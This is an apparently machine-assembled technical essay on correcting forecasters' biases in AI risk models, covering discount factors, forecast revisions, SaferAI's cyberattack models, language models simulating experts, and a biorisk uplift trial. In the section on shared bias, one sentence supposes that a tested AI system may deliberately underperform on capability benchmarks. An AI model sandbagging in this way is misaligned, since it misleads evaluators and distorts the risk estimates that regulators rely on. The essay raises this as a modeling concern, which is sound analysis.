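The newest outcome has a weight of 1, the one before it δ, the one before that δ², and so on. Their sum can never exceed 1/(1 − δ), which is 5 for a δ of 0.8 and 20 for a δ of 0.95. At that limit, each step removes as much weight as the new outcome adds, as *Stochastic optimization methods through statistical whitening* (2026) shows for the same kind of discounting. An outcome loses half its weight after about 3 newer ones if δ is 0.8, and about 14 if δ is 0.95.

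*Online Bootstrap Inference for the Trend of Nonstationary Time Series* (2026) defines effective sample size differently, as (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), which gives 9 and 39 for these two values. This measure reflects only the chance scatter left in the weighted average. The lower figures of 5 and 20 also account for changes in the bias since the older outcomes, so they are the right ones for setting the width of a correction.

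Discounting sets W to V(1 − δ)/δ, so it assumes the most drift when the analyst knows least about the expert. *Adaptive Dynamic Model Averaging with an Application to House Price Forecasting* (2019) points out the same link between estimation error and assumed variability. There is no reason for a new expert's bias to move faster than a familiar one's, but the effect fades as the record grows.

Analysts also have to decide what counts as a step. All seven questions in the AI Digest survey asked about the end of 2025. If an analyst entered them one after another with a δ of 0.8, the first would get about a quarter of the last one's weight, although both concern the same date. The discount should apply once per period, however many outcomes arrive together.

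### Ten errors with a change of sign

A hypothetical forecaster makes ten log errors, in this order: −1.2, −0.1, −1.3, −0.2, −0.7, +0.2, +1.3, +0.1, +1.2, +0.7. The first five average −0.7 and the last five +0.7, so b jumped from 0.5 to 2 halfway through. The table shows the b an analyst would estimate with no prior.

| Outcomes so far | Latest log error | No discounting | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
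| 5 | −0.7 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 6 | +0.2 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 7 | +1.3 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
| 8 | +0.1 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| 9 | +1.2 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.35 |
| 10 | +0.7 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.48 |

Just after the change, all three methods roughly double an estimate that is already twice what it should be. By the tenth outcome, the analyst who doesn't discount thinks the forecaster is unbiased but erratic, with a σ of 0.90, although the scatter within each half is only 0.55. A δ of 0.95 barely helps, because ten outcomes are too few for such a mild discount to matter. A δ of 0.8 recovers a little over half of the new bias.

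Faster learning makes the estimate of b less precise when the bias is stable. The next table shows the factor by which the learned b may be off in either direction (90% range), assuming a constant bias and a σ of 0.5.

| | After 10 outcomes | After 100 outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 1.30 | 1.09 |
| δ = 0.95 | 1.30 | 1.14 |
| δ = 0.8 | 1.36 | 1.32 |

Discounting loses little precision when the record is short. After 100 outcomes, though, an analyst who uses a δ of 0.8 has lost nearly all the precision that the last ninety could have added. This loss matters mainly when a PRA multiplies several of one expert's estimates. With six estimates, the variance of the product's log error after 100 outcomes is 10σ² with discounting and 6.4σ² without it.

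### Choosing the discount factor

An analyst can let the record choose δ. For each candidate value, the analyst goes through the outcomes in order, predicts each log error from the earlier ones and notes the probability density given to the error that occurred. Multiplying these densities gives a likelihood for δ:

p(δ | e₁, …, eₙ) ∝ p(δ) · Πₜ p(eₜ | e₁, …, eₜ₋₁, δ)

*Product Partition Dynamic Generalized Linear Models* (2021) uses this formula, and its prior for δ is a beta distribution, which covers the values from 0 to 1. More often, analysts try a few values of δ close to 1 and compare the results.

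The ten errors above show how little an analyst can learn about δ from a short record. The first five favor no discounting over a δ of 0.8 by only 1.1 to 1, which doesn't help the analyst choose between them before the bias changes. All ten favor the δ of 0.8 by 47 to 1 if the analyst knows that σ is 0.5. If the analyst must also learn σ, with the same prior as for the engineer's five failure rates, the ratio drops to 2.3 to 1, because a large σ explains the errors almost as well as a moving bias. The bias in this example jumped by nearly three times the scatter, and ten outcomes would provide almost no evidence about a slow drift.

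*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* (2016) generally recommends δ values between 0.9 and 0.99, tested on an initial stretch of data. Values that are too low can slightly improve short-term forecasts but do badly at longer horizons, while values too close to 1 adapt too slowly. A δ of 0.9 corresponds to a memory of 10 outcomes, and 0.99 to a memory of 100. Few experts in risk analysis have records that long, so for most of them the recommended range means little or no discounting. *A Causal Framework for Evaluating Jointly Longitudinal Outcomes and Surrogate Markers* advises going slightly below the δ that earlier studies imply, to err towards flexibility. An analyst with only a handful of outcomes would do better to report the corrected estimate for δ values of both 1 and 0.8. If the two estimates differ much, the record can't support a precise correction.

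### Gradual drift and sudden breaks

A random walk describes a bias that changes in many small steps, such as the bias of an engineer who slowly gains experience. Its steps are equally likely to go up or down, so the learned bias lags behind a steady trend. If the log bias rises by 0.1 with every outcome, the learned value eventually trails by 0.4 when δ is 0.8 and by 1.9 when δ is 0.95.

A new method or a bug fix changes the bias abruptly. The analyst can model this by assuming that the bias stays constant except for a small chance, at each outcome, that it is drawn afresh. Suppose that chance is 5%, with at most one break, and that b has a prior median of 1 and a log variance of 0.5 both before and after the break. The analyst again knows that σ is 0.5. In the example, the probability that a break has occurred is about 20% after the sixth outcome and 90% after the seventh. The learned b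 is 1.7 after the seventh outcome, compared with 1.01 from discounting, and reaches 1.9 by the tenth. If no break appears, the model keeps nearly all of the information in the old record.

One freak error can lead the break model to signal a lasting change in bias when there was none. If the sixth log error had been +1.3, that error alone would have raised the probability of a break to nearly 90%, although the forecaster might only have misread the question. With heavier tails for ε, it would take a second large error to make a break that probable. Discounting reacts less to any one error, so it is safer when the analyst has no particular reason to expect a break.

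### A dynamic model of sparse forecasts

Ville Satopää and four colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania faced a related problem in *Probability aggregation in time-series*. They had forecasts from 2,365 people on 166 political and economic questions that were open between September 2011 and May 2013, such as whether all 17 eurozone countries would ratify an expanded bailout fund by a given date. An average of 784 people answered each question, but the typical forecaster answered it only once, so they couldn't use methods that need a regular series of forecasts from each expert.

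Their model treats the right probability of an event as a hidden quantity that moves from day to day. If X is its log odds and Y is a forecaster's stated log odds, then

Yₜ = f · Xₜ + noise

Xₜ = γXₜ₋₁ + wₜ

Forecasters rate their own expertise from 1 to 5, and everyone with the same rating has the same factor f. A value below 1 means that the group states probabilities too close to 50%. The constant γ lets the probability move towards 0 or 1 as the deadline approaches. A Kalman filter estimates X even on days when few or no people made a forecast. The model estimates the variance of the daily steps separately for each question, and it was about seven times as large for the bailout fund as for a question about the Japanese stock market.

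The forecasts alone can't determine f, because doubling every group's f and halving X would fit them equally well. Satopää and colleagues therefore set the scale using events with known outcomes. On questions left out of the fitting, the model's average daily Brier score was 0.096. The same dynamic model without a bias correction scored 0.100, and a moving average that gave more weight to recent forecasts scored 0.111.

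All five groups were underconfident, though the group that claimed the most expertise was the least underconfident. This result doesn't necessarily apply to individual members, because a group can be underconfident even if every member is calibrated, as in Kahn's model.

This model lets the event's probability change but keeps f fixed for the whole 19 months, so it can't detect forecasters who improve. *Bayesian Predictive Synthesis with Outcome-Dependent Pools* (2018) gives each forecaster a bias term that changes over time, and uses discount factors to widen the analyst's uncertainty about that bias between forecasts. This approach requires repeated forecasts from the same people, which Satopää and colleagues mostly lacked.

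### Todd's two corrections

Benjamin Todd's forecasts of AI progress show how quickly a measured bias can go out of date. Besides his low forecast for FrontierMath, he predicted in 2025 that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro would reach 23% by the end of 2026. According to Todd, it had already reached 53% by the end of 2025, so the log error is −0.83 or lower. Together, the two forecasts give a b of about 0.38.

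Todd blames his errors on a habit of choosing forecasts between the older trend and the faster one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow when progress is steady on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is comparable to one from 10% to 20%, not 10% to 12%. He writes that he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his later forecasts were more accurate.

If he is right, an analyst should not divide his newer forecasts by 0.38. His median forecast for the leading AI companies' annualized revenue at the end of 2026 was $225 billion, which he thinks may be too high. Dividing by 0.38 would raise it to about $590 billion, when OpenAI and Anthropic together had only passed $100 billion in July.

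The evidence that he has improved is his own account, and he doesn't give separate scores for his forecasts before and after the change. People who have just found the cause of a mistake may overestimate how well they have fixed it. But an analyst can check his explanation before any of his new benchmark forecasts resolve. If he has stopped averaging the two trends, those forecasts should be close to the faster trend.

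### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have changed both their method and their forecasts, and they keep unusually good records of the changes. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the dates by which Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland gave an even chance of AGI, meaning an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row applies the shift of about 1.5 years reported in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

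| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Turn of 2024–25 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | end of 2030 | start of 2035 |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 |

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues moved their forecasts earlier again. They now gave a 35% to 65% chance of AGI before 2028, depending on the forecaster. They also expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Such a system would make a company's human researchers unnecessary.

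The move to later dates during 2025 came largely from a new model. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares the two versions using Lifland's median settings. The old model gave January 2027 for an AI that outperforms the best programmers, and the new one gave December 2031. About two of the five years came from a smaller effect of AI on AI research before that point, partly because the old model had a bug and ignored diminishing returns. Slower growth in computing power and staff, limits on experiments, and revised settings each added about a year. The project said these repairs had changed its views more than new evidence about AI had.

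An analyst could not have foreseen that change from any outcome in a track record. The AI Futures Project first estimated that progress was running at 65% of the scenario's pace. An analyst who applied that figure to the new model's forecast of December 2031 would have moved the date to early 2035, correcting for an error that the forecasters had already tried to remove. The later revisions moved the forecast earlier. The correction itself also changed, because the project later raised its 65% estimate to about 75%.

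The forecasters also had to judge whether faster progress would last. In December 2025, Kokotajlo leaned towards thinking that the speedup since 2024 was temporary, because companies couldn't keep scaling up one stage of training at the same rate. New measurements continued the faster trend, and by April he had cut his estimate of how long METR's time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to 4. Todd had faced the same question a year earlier, and both men at first gave the older, slower trend too much weight.

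Forecasters can also overreact. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are "updating too quickly" on METR's report about faster progress at Anthropic. In his view, the report is evidence about automating AI research, but not about whether automated research soon leads to AI that beats experts at everything. An analyst can't yet score either side, because a revised forecast isn't an outcome, and the direction of revisions is at most a hint. Lifland's recorded medians moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests that he was reacting too slowly, because good forecasters should revise in either direction about equally often. But an analyst who then predicted further moves in the same direction would have seemed wrong in January 2026, though right by November.

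### When a new method resets the record

*Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting* advises analysts to stay open to intervening in the model by hand, and a published change of method is a good occasion. The analyst doesn't have to choose between keeping the old record and deleting it. If the change may have shifted the log bias by an amount with mean zero and variance J, a record worth κ outcomes is afterwards worth

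1 / (1/κ + J/σ²)

For a record of 20 outcomes and a σ of 0.5, the results are:

| Likely shift in log bias (√J) | Outcomes the old record is still worth |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.25 |

A change that might plausibly shift an expert's estimates by a factor of 1.6 therefore makes their past record nearly useless for estimating their current bias. The little information that remains should be combined with the average bias of the expert's colleagues, as for a newcomer.

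The choice of J depends on where the old errors came from. A five-year shift between two versions of a model justifies a large J for the dates the model produces. But *AI 2027* also overestimated how much the public would care about AI, and that forecast didn't depend on the part of the model that changed, so the old error still counts. Announcing a new method isn't enough to justify a large J, because if experts could clear a bad record by renaming their method, those with the worst records would do so most often.

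### Correcting twice

An expert who sees the same outcomes as the analyst may correct the same bias. Suppose both notice that her estimates are half the true values. If she starts doubling them and the analyst keeps dividing by 0.5, the result is twice the true value. With a discount factor δ of 0.8 and a long record, the analyst needs about three more outcomes to remove half of this error on the log scale. Without discounting, and with 20 old outcomes, the analyst needs another 20.

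The analyst should therefore check which adjustments a forecast already includes. When the AI Futures Project introduced its new model, the output with Lifland's settings was late 2030 for full automation of coding. His own forecast was mid-2032, mainly because he expected the model to contain unknown mistakes and to neglect data shortages. He had adjusted the old model's output in a similar way, but he adjusted the new model's output less because the new model was better tested. The model's output and the adjusted forecast need separate track records, since a bias learned from one doesn't apply to the other.

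If the expert can't or won't say whether she has already corrected for her bias, the analyst can average over the two possibilities. If b was 0.5 and there is an even chance that she has already removed this bias, the expected log bias is −0.35 instead of −0.69, so the analyst divides her estimate by 0.71 and adds 0.12 to the variance.

Scoring experts can also change what they report. Valsecchi describes a 1989 result by Bayarri and DeGroot about experts who want more weight in future decisions. An expert whose weight is close to zero does best by assigning all the probability to a single outcome, while one whose weight is close to one avoids dramatic forecasts. An expert's bias could then depend on her current weight and shift each time the analyst updated her record.

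## Recalibrating the nodes of an AI risk model

AI risk models take most of their numbers from experts, as the early reactor studies did. Some of the most detailed models come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack. Neither paper corrects an estimate for the expert's past errors. An analyst could start making such corrections for some nodes within months, but other nodes may never produce enough outcomes to make them possible.

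### Nine models of cyberattacks

Each scenario combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. The scenarios range from amateurs sending phishing emails to the most capable states stealing secrets. In all nine, the expected damage per year is a product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of success at each step of an attack. Murray and colleagues take these steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of 14 hacking tactics, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every one.

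Murray and colleagues first estimate the factors for attackers who get no useful help from AI. They draw these baseline values from incident reports, case studies and industry statistics. A cybersecurity expert then reviews each model. To test one reviewer, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. He can evidently spot a planted error, but the test doesn't show that the other nine values were right.

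Experts then estimate how AI would change each factor, an effect nobody has measured. In a typical question, the expert reads a description of a programming task and supposes that it is the hardest one an AI model can reliably solve. The expert then estimates how likely a criminal group with full access to that model is to develop the malware it needs. The tasks come from two benchmarks: Cybench, a set of 40 hacking-contest problems, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws from bug bounty programs. Five tasks of increasing difficulty give five points on a curve that links a model's test score to the factor.

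SaferAI approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to make these estimates for one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small company. With ten factors and five levels of capability, the scenario requires up to 50 estimates from each expert. For each estimate, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed their answers and revised them.

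A Bayesian network combines the results. It is a diagram showing which quantities depend on which others, with a probability distribution at each node. The program repeatedly picks an expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. Using one expert per round preserves that expert's tendencies across factors. If an expert puts every factor too high, the overestimates compound, as they should. But the simulation does not account for an error that all nine experts share.

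The AI systems available in autumn 2025 raised the risk above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios. The autumn 2025 setting assumed a model that solves 55% of Cybench's tasks, and the best score had reached 82% by the end of the year. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Human experts and language models

Nine scenarios need thousands of estimates, far more than nine people have time to make. For the eight scenarios other than ransomware, Murray and colleagues therefore used Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic language model, which answered as five invented cybersecurity experts. They compared its estimates with the human panel's on the ransomware scenario.

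The model's probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, were up to 70% lower. These gaps multiply because three of the four factors are quantities. If the model's estimates of all three were half the human estimates, its total would be an eighth of the human total. In the full calculation, the two estimates of the increase in risk could differ more than tenfold.

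An analyst could multiply the model's quantities by the typical gap, but this would only reproduce the human panel's biases. The true values are unknown, so nobody can tell from the comparison which panel was closer.

The language model also made errors that can be detected without knowing the outcomes. It sometimes estimated less risk from a more capable AI system, even though the question defined that system as able to do everything the weaker one could. In two scenarios, current AI appeared to reduce the risk below the baseline, partly because the model gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For a lognormal factor, reducing the standard deviation of the logarithm from 1 to 0.5 lowers the mean by 31% even if the median stays the same.

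Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, come closer to giving language models a track record. (Mario Fritz is also an author of SaferAI's cyber report.) They hid one AI system's success rate on a security benchmark, showed a panel of five simulated experts the other systems' rates, and asked the panel to estimate the hidden one. With GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 simulating the experts, the average error was about 4 to 6 percentage points, and the correlation with the true rates was between 0.91 and 0.98. The panels' plausible ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

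An analyst could use these results to widen a language model's ranges for similar questions, but they are less informative about its estimates of criminals' behavior. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the AI systems and benchmarks, the correlation turned negative on two of the three benchmarks. Most of the panels' skill therefore came from knowing which systems were strong, and an analyst can't tell from that how many ransomware groups will use them.

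Lorenz and Fritz also repeated SaferAI's ransomware elicitation and found a systematic gap between the panels on one question. They traced it to ambiguous wording about which conditions the estimate should assume, and the estimates became consistent once they clarified the question. Correcting the gap as bias would have been a mistake, because the panels had interpreted the question differently.

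### What SaferAI does instead of correction

SaferAI gives its experts forecasting advice and simple calibration exercises, and superforecasters question their reasoning during the discussion. These measures may improve the estimates, but no later step adjusts an estimate using measured errors. The simulation also gives every expert the same weight.

The closest thing to a score compares the experts with one another. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when they were further from the group's average. The correlation ran from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. This check can identify experts who disagree with the group but don't allow for being wrong. However, an expert who is confidently right when everyone else is wrong would also score badly. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that all the experts might be far from the truth.

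SaferAI plans to compare its models with outcomes. Murray and colleagues want to record predictions before trials that measure how much AI helps people carry out cyberattacks. They also suggest checking the models against security firms' attack data. For example, one of their ransomware models predicts a substantial increase in attacks per criminal group once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, and security firms should be able to see that increase.

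These comparisons would supply the missing track record. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 experts judged validation and updating to be among the least developed parts of the field.

### Which nodes produce outcomes

The four types of node in the table differ greatly in how soon an analyst can score an estimate. The waiting times are rough.

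| Node | Available outcomes | Typical wait | What the outcomes leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability level | Benchmark scores and other model tests | Weeks to months | Whether the skill is useful in a real attack |
| Attackers and attempts | Security firms' counts and incident databases | Months to a year | Attempts that failed or that nobody noticed |
| Success given an attempt | Randomized trials and simulated networks | Months per trial | Real attackers and defenders who respond to them |
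| Size of harm | Ransom payments and recovery costs | A year or more | Losses that victims hide, and very rare disasters |

Capability forecasts are the easiest to check against outcomes, and they make up nearly all of the AI forecasting record. SaferAI's models don't need such a forecast if the user already knows the AI system's test score. The experts estimate what that score implies for attacks, but few outcomes are available to check those estimates.

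New counts of attackers and attempts come out regularly, but they are incomplete. Murray and colleagues note that attackers usually publicize only their successes, while victims can report only the attacks they detect and may stay silent to protect their reputations. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts the OECD's records of AI incidents and hazards from January 2020 to August 2026. The incidents come from media reports, so a rise may partly reflect more coverage. Forecasts of next year's count can be scored exactly, but the score would measure how well someone predicts the number of recorded incidents, while the node requires the actual number of attacks.

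Jackson and colleagues expect the baseline, attacks made without AI help, to become difficult to identify too, as attackers adopt AI in less obvious ways. Analysts should therefore score the predicted number of attacks, which can be counted, separately from the predicted increase due to AI, which also depends on how many attacks there would have been without it.

Experts who estimate the size of harm can get useful feedback from ordinary losses within a year or two, although ransom payments fluctuate a lot. But the mean harm may depend mostly on disasters that haven't happened, so an expert with an excellent record on typical ransoms could still be badly wrong about an attack that shuts down a national payment system.

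### A checkable date and an uncheckable risk

A single survey can contain both kinds of forecast. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters about accidental or deliberate epidemics caused by people. The median expert put the annual chance of one that kills more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% assuming that AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

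Participants also forecast when AI would reach that level, and most expected it after 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. The forecast wait of about five years was therefore too long by a factor of roughly ten or more.

As with the benchmark forecasts in the 2022 tournament, this error doesn't show whether the 1.5% risk estimate is too high or too low. The data won't settle it either, since almost 250 years would have to pass without such an epidemic before the evidence favored 0.3% over 1.5% by 20 to 1. The same problem affects the experts' estimates of how well safeguards would work. They thought that if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the risk would be 1.25%, and that two safeguards together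 would reduce it to 0.4%.

The early arrival changes the risk estimate but doesn't require recalibration. The capability node has an observed value, so the analyst can replace the forecast with that value and use the experts' own conditional estimate of 1.5%. Multiplying 1.5% by a correction for "underestimating AI" would count the early arrival twice.

However, a later survey casts some doubt on the 1.5%. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 77 people after o3 had passed the test. Their median estimate of the risk for 2028 was 0.3%, although the question was slightly broader and also counted outbreaks causing $1 trillion in damage. The respondents were not the same people as before, and some may not have known about o3's result. But people may also give a high number when asked to imagine a capability, then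 take it less seriously once it exists. If so, conditional estimates have their own bias, which an analyst could measure by asking the same experts again after the condition is met.

### A trial close to the node

The later survey was mainly about a randomized trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. The trial gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks related to reconstructing a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the others could also use language models, including some models without their usual biosecurity safeguards. The trial measured something close to a "success given an attempt" node, and the forecasters answered before they knew the result.

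| | Success with internet only | Success with language models too | Log error with language models | Log error of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | +1.65 | +1.05 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +1.12 | +0.93 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | +2.04 | +0.53 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | | |

Every group overestimated the success rates. Virologists overestimated them most, but their medians imply the smallest increase from AI, so they look most accurate on the ratio of success with AI to success without it. Before choosing a bias factor, the analyst has to decide whether to correct that ratio, for a model that multiplies a baseline by an AI effect, or the success rate itself, for a model that uses it directly.

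The ratio is also much less certain than the level. The percentages correspond to about five successes among 76 people and four among 77. The 1/k rule for small counts gives the log of the observed ratio a standard deviation of 0.67, so the true ratio could plausibly be between 0.26 and 2.4. The forecasters' implied ratio of 2.25 is just inside this range. They clearly overestimated how many novices would succeed, but the trial doesn't prove that they overestimated how much AI helps.

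A record of capability forecasts would have made the correction worse. Forecasters have often underestimated benchmark scores. If an analyst had estimated b as 0.5 from such scores and applied it to the trial, the forecast of 27% would have become 54%, ten times the actual result.

Researchers use the word "uplift" for the help AI gives on tasks with very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that language models can enable people with little biology training to match or exceed experts on computer-based tasks. A forecaster might overestimate uplift in either this study or the laboratory trial and underestimate it in the other.

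### Adding transfer error

The transfer error can enter the model as one more term:

ln b(node) = ln b(record) + t

Here t is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation sₜ. If s is the analyst's uncertainty about the bias in the record and σ is the expert's scatter, the variance of the corrected log estimate under a flat prior is

σ² + s² + sₜ²

Suppose an expert estimates that a criminal group makes 20 attempts a year. Her record has a b of 0.5, an s of 0.2 and a σ of 0.8. Without correction, the median is 20 and the 90% range is 5 to 75. Correction doubles the median to 40, and the range depends on how closely her record resembles the node.

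| sₜ | Corrected median | 90% range | Chance that she tends to understate at this node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 10 to 155 | over 99% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 9 to 181 | 94% |
| 1 | 40 | 5 to 337 | 75% |
| 2 | 40 | 1 to 1,400 | 64% |

In the last row, the correction moves the median by a factor of 2 and widens the range from a factor of 4 to a factor of 35 each way. The analyst hardly knows whether the expert's bias is upward or downward, so consulting the record mainly adds uncertainty to the estimate.

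The median stays at 40 only on the assumption that t has a mean of zero, and the laboratory trial shows how that assumption can fail. If forecasters tend to underestimate what AI can do on tests but overestimate what people can do with it, the average transfer error between these types of question isn't zero. An analyst who has outcomes for both types of question can estimate the difference. For an analyst who has only capability outcomes, leaving the median unchanged and widening the range is safer.

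There is no good estimate of sₜ for AI risk. The forecasters' log error was +1.65 in the trial, while another panel of experts had a log error of −0.86 on a coding benchmark. Some of that gap of about 2.5 is scatter, and the people were different, but an sₜ of 0.4 between these two kinds of question still seems too small.

### Shared bias in a chain of four nodes

Suppose a model has 50 criminal groups, each making 20 attempts a year, with a 2% chance of success and $500,000 of damage per success. Multiplying these estimates gives $10 million of damage a year. Each estimate has an independent log error with a standard deviation of 0.8. All four also share a log bias with a standard deviation of 0.4, perhaps because the experts misjudge how useful AI is to criminals.

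The independent errors contribute 4 × 0.8² = 2.56 to the variance of the log of the product. The shared bias shifts all four nodes in the same direction, so it contributes (4 × 0.4)² = 2.56. If an analyst treats it as a separate error at each node, its contribution falls to 4 × 0.4² = 0.64.

| Treatment of the shared bias | Factor each way (90%) | 90% range | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 14 | $0.7m to $139m | $36m |
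| Treated as independent | 19 | $0.5m to $190m | $50m |
| Shared by all four nodes | 41 | $0.2m to $413m | $129m |

Treating the bias as shared also raises the mean, the figure SaferAI reports for each scenario, from $50 million to $129 million.

The calculation assumes that the bias affects every node the same way. SaferAI's language model gave probabilities similar to the human panel's but lower quantities, so a bias might affect only some nodes. If it affects just the three quantities here, the factor is 27.

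AI risk models have several possible sources of shared bias. Jackson and colleagues write that most current models treat their parameters as independent, which is rarely justified because an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. SaferAI's models capture part of this dependence by conditioning every factor on test scores. But the scores themselves may be too low, because the testers didn't get the best performance out of the system or because the system deliberately underperformed. Murray and colleagues expect that this possibility, if modeled explicitly, would matter more than any other parameter. Scores that were too low would also affect all nine scenarios, so adding more scenarios wouldn't average out the error.

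### A recalibration procedure

An analyst could add recalibration to a method like SaferAI's without changing the scenarios or the network.

1. **Log every estimate before its outcome is known.** The log should include the date, the definition, the assumed conditions, the evidence shown to the expert and, for a language model, its version and prompt. It also needs the expert's median. SaferAI treats the best guess as the mode. For a lognormal distribution with a log standard deviation of 0.8, the mode is only 53% of the median, so a perfectly unbiased expert would appear to have a b of about 0.5.

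2. **Add calibration questions close to each node.** For attempts, the analyst might ask how many attacks per group a security firm will report next quarter. For success, the question could be about the result of a trial that is still running, as in the Active Site survey. Five questions for each of the four node types would add 20 to the 50 estimates that SaferAI's experts already make. This is a real burden, since a single model can take an expert up to a month of part-time work. Language models can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, but the answers must not have appeared in their training data.

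3. **Correct only where the record is relevant.** The analyst should choose sₜ for each node before seeing the outcomes, because it is tempting afterwards to call an embarrassing record irrelevant. If the record contains questions of the same type, the analyst shrinks the measured bias towards zero and corrects the median. If not, the median stays where it is and the range widens. Old outcomes count for less, particularly after a change of method.

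4. **Draw the shared bias once per simulation run.** The program should apply the same draw to every node that the bias affects. Drawing a new value at each node would produce the factor of 19 instead of 41.

5. **Report the result with and without correction.** Readers can then see how much of the answer comes from the experts and how much from the analyst's view of them.

The last step matters even when the correction is small. Suppose the record for the four-node chain is relevant and gives a b of 0.8 at every node. Dividing each estimate by 0.8 raises it by 25%, but raises the product from $10 million to $24 million. If a regulator's limit is $100 million a year, the chance of exceeding it is 8% with the original estimates and no shared bias. Including the uncertainty about shared bias raises that chance to 15%, and correcting the medians as well raises it to 27%. A regulator who would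 act at 10% should know that the decision depends on how bias is treated.

Experts may already have corrected their own forecasts by the time the analyst adjusts them. After learning the trial result, most forecasters in the survey by Parry and colleagues lowered their forecasts for future trials, and the new median for a 2026 repeat was 7%. Dividing 7% by the bias from the first trial would give a forecast of just over 1%.

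### False precision

The skeptic's objection to the 1979 core-melt study, that equations only make guesswork look scientific, also applies to recalibrating an AI risk model. Participants in the workshop Jackson and colleagues describe were skeptical of detailed models built on sparse data, because the detail can give a false sense of accuracy. Modeling dependence can also introduce new parameters so uncertain that they defeat its purpose. Recalibration adds at least three parameters (b, s and sₜ).

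The procedure usually makes the answer less precise. In the four-node example, it widens the range from a factor of 14 in each direction to a factor of 41. An analyst who leaves out s and sₜ is still guessing their values, because omitting them sets both to zero, which is hard to believe given the laboratory trial.

But the width of the range is itself a guess. With a shared uncertainty of 0.2 instead of 0.4, the factor is 19, and with 0.8 it is 360. Nobody has measured which value suits a panel of cybersecurity experts, so a range of "$242,000 to $413 million" is too precise to report. The analyst should round to roughly the nearest power of ten, show the result for several values of s, and say which values come from outcomes and which from judgment.

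The model can still be useful for some purposes despite this much uncertainty. If a defense halves the chance that an attack succeeds, it halves the expected damage whether the starting figure is $10 million or $100 million. A bias that multiplies both sides of a comparison by the same factor cancels out, so the model may rank two defenses correctly even when its dollar figures are badly wrong. Jackson and colleagues make a similar point about models that give different figures for total damage but identify the same measures as most effective. The ranking still depends on the experts' estimates of how well each defense works, which could also be wrong.

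The bias doesn't cancel when a regulator compares the total with a fixed limit. An uncorrected estimate with a narrow range is especially misleading for this comparison, and an estimate corrected using only benchmark forecasts may be no better.
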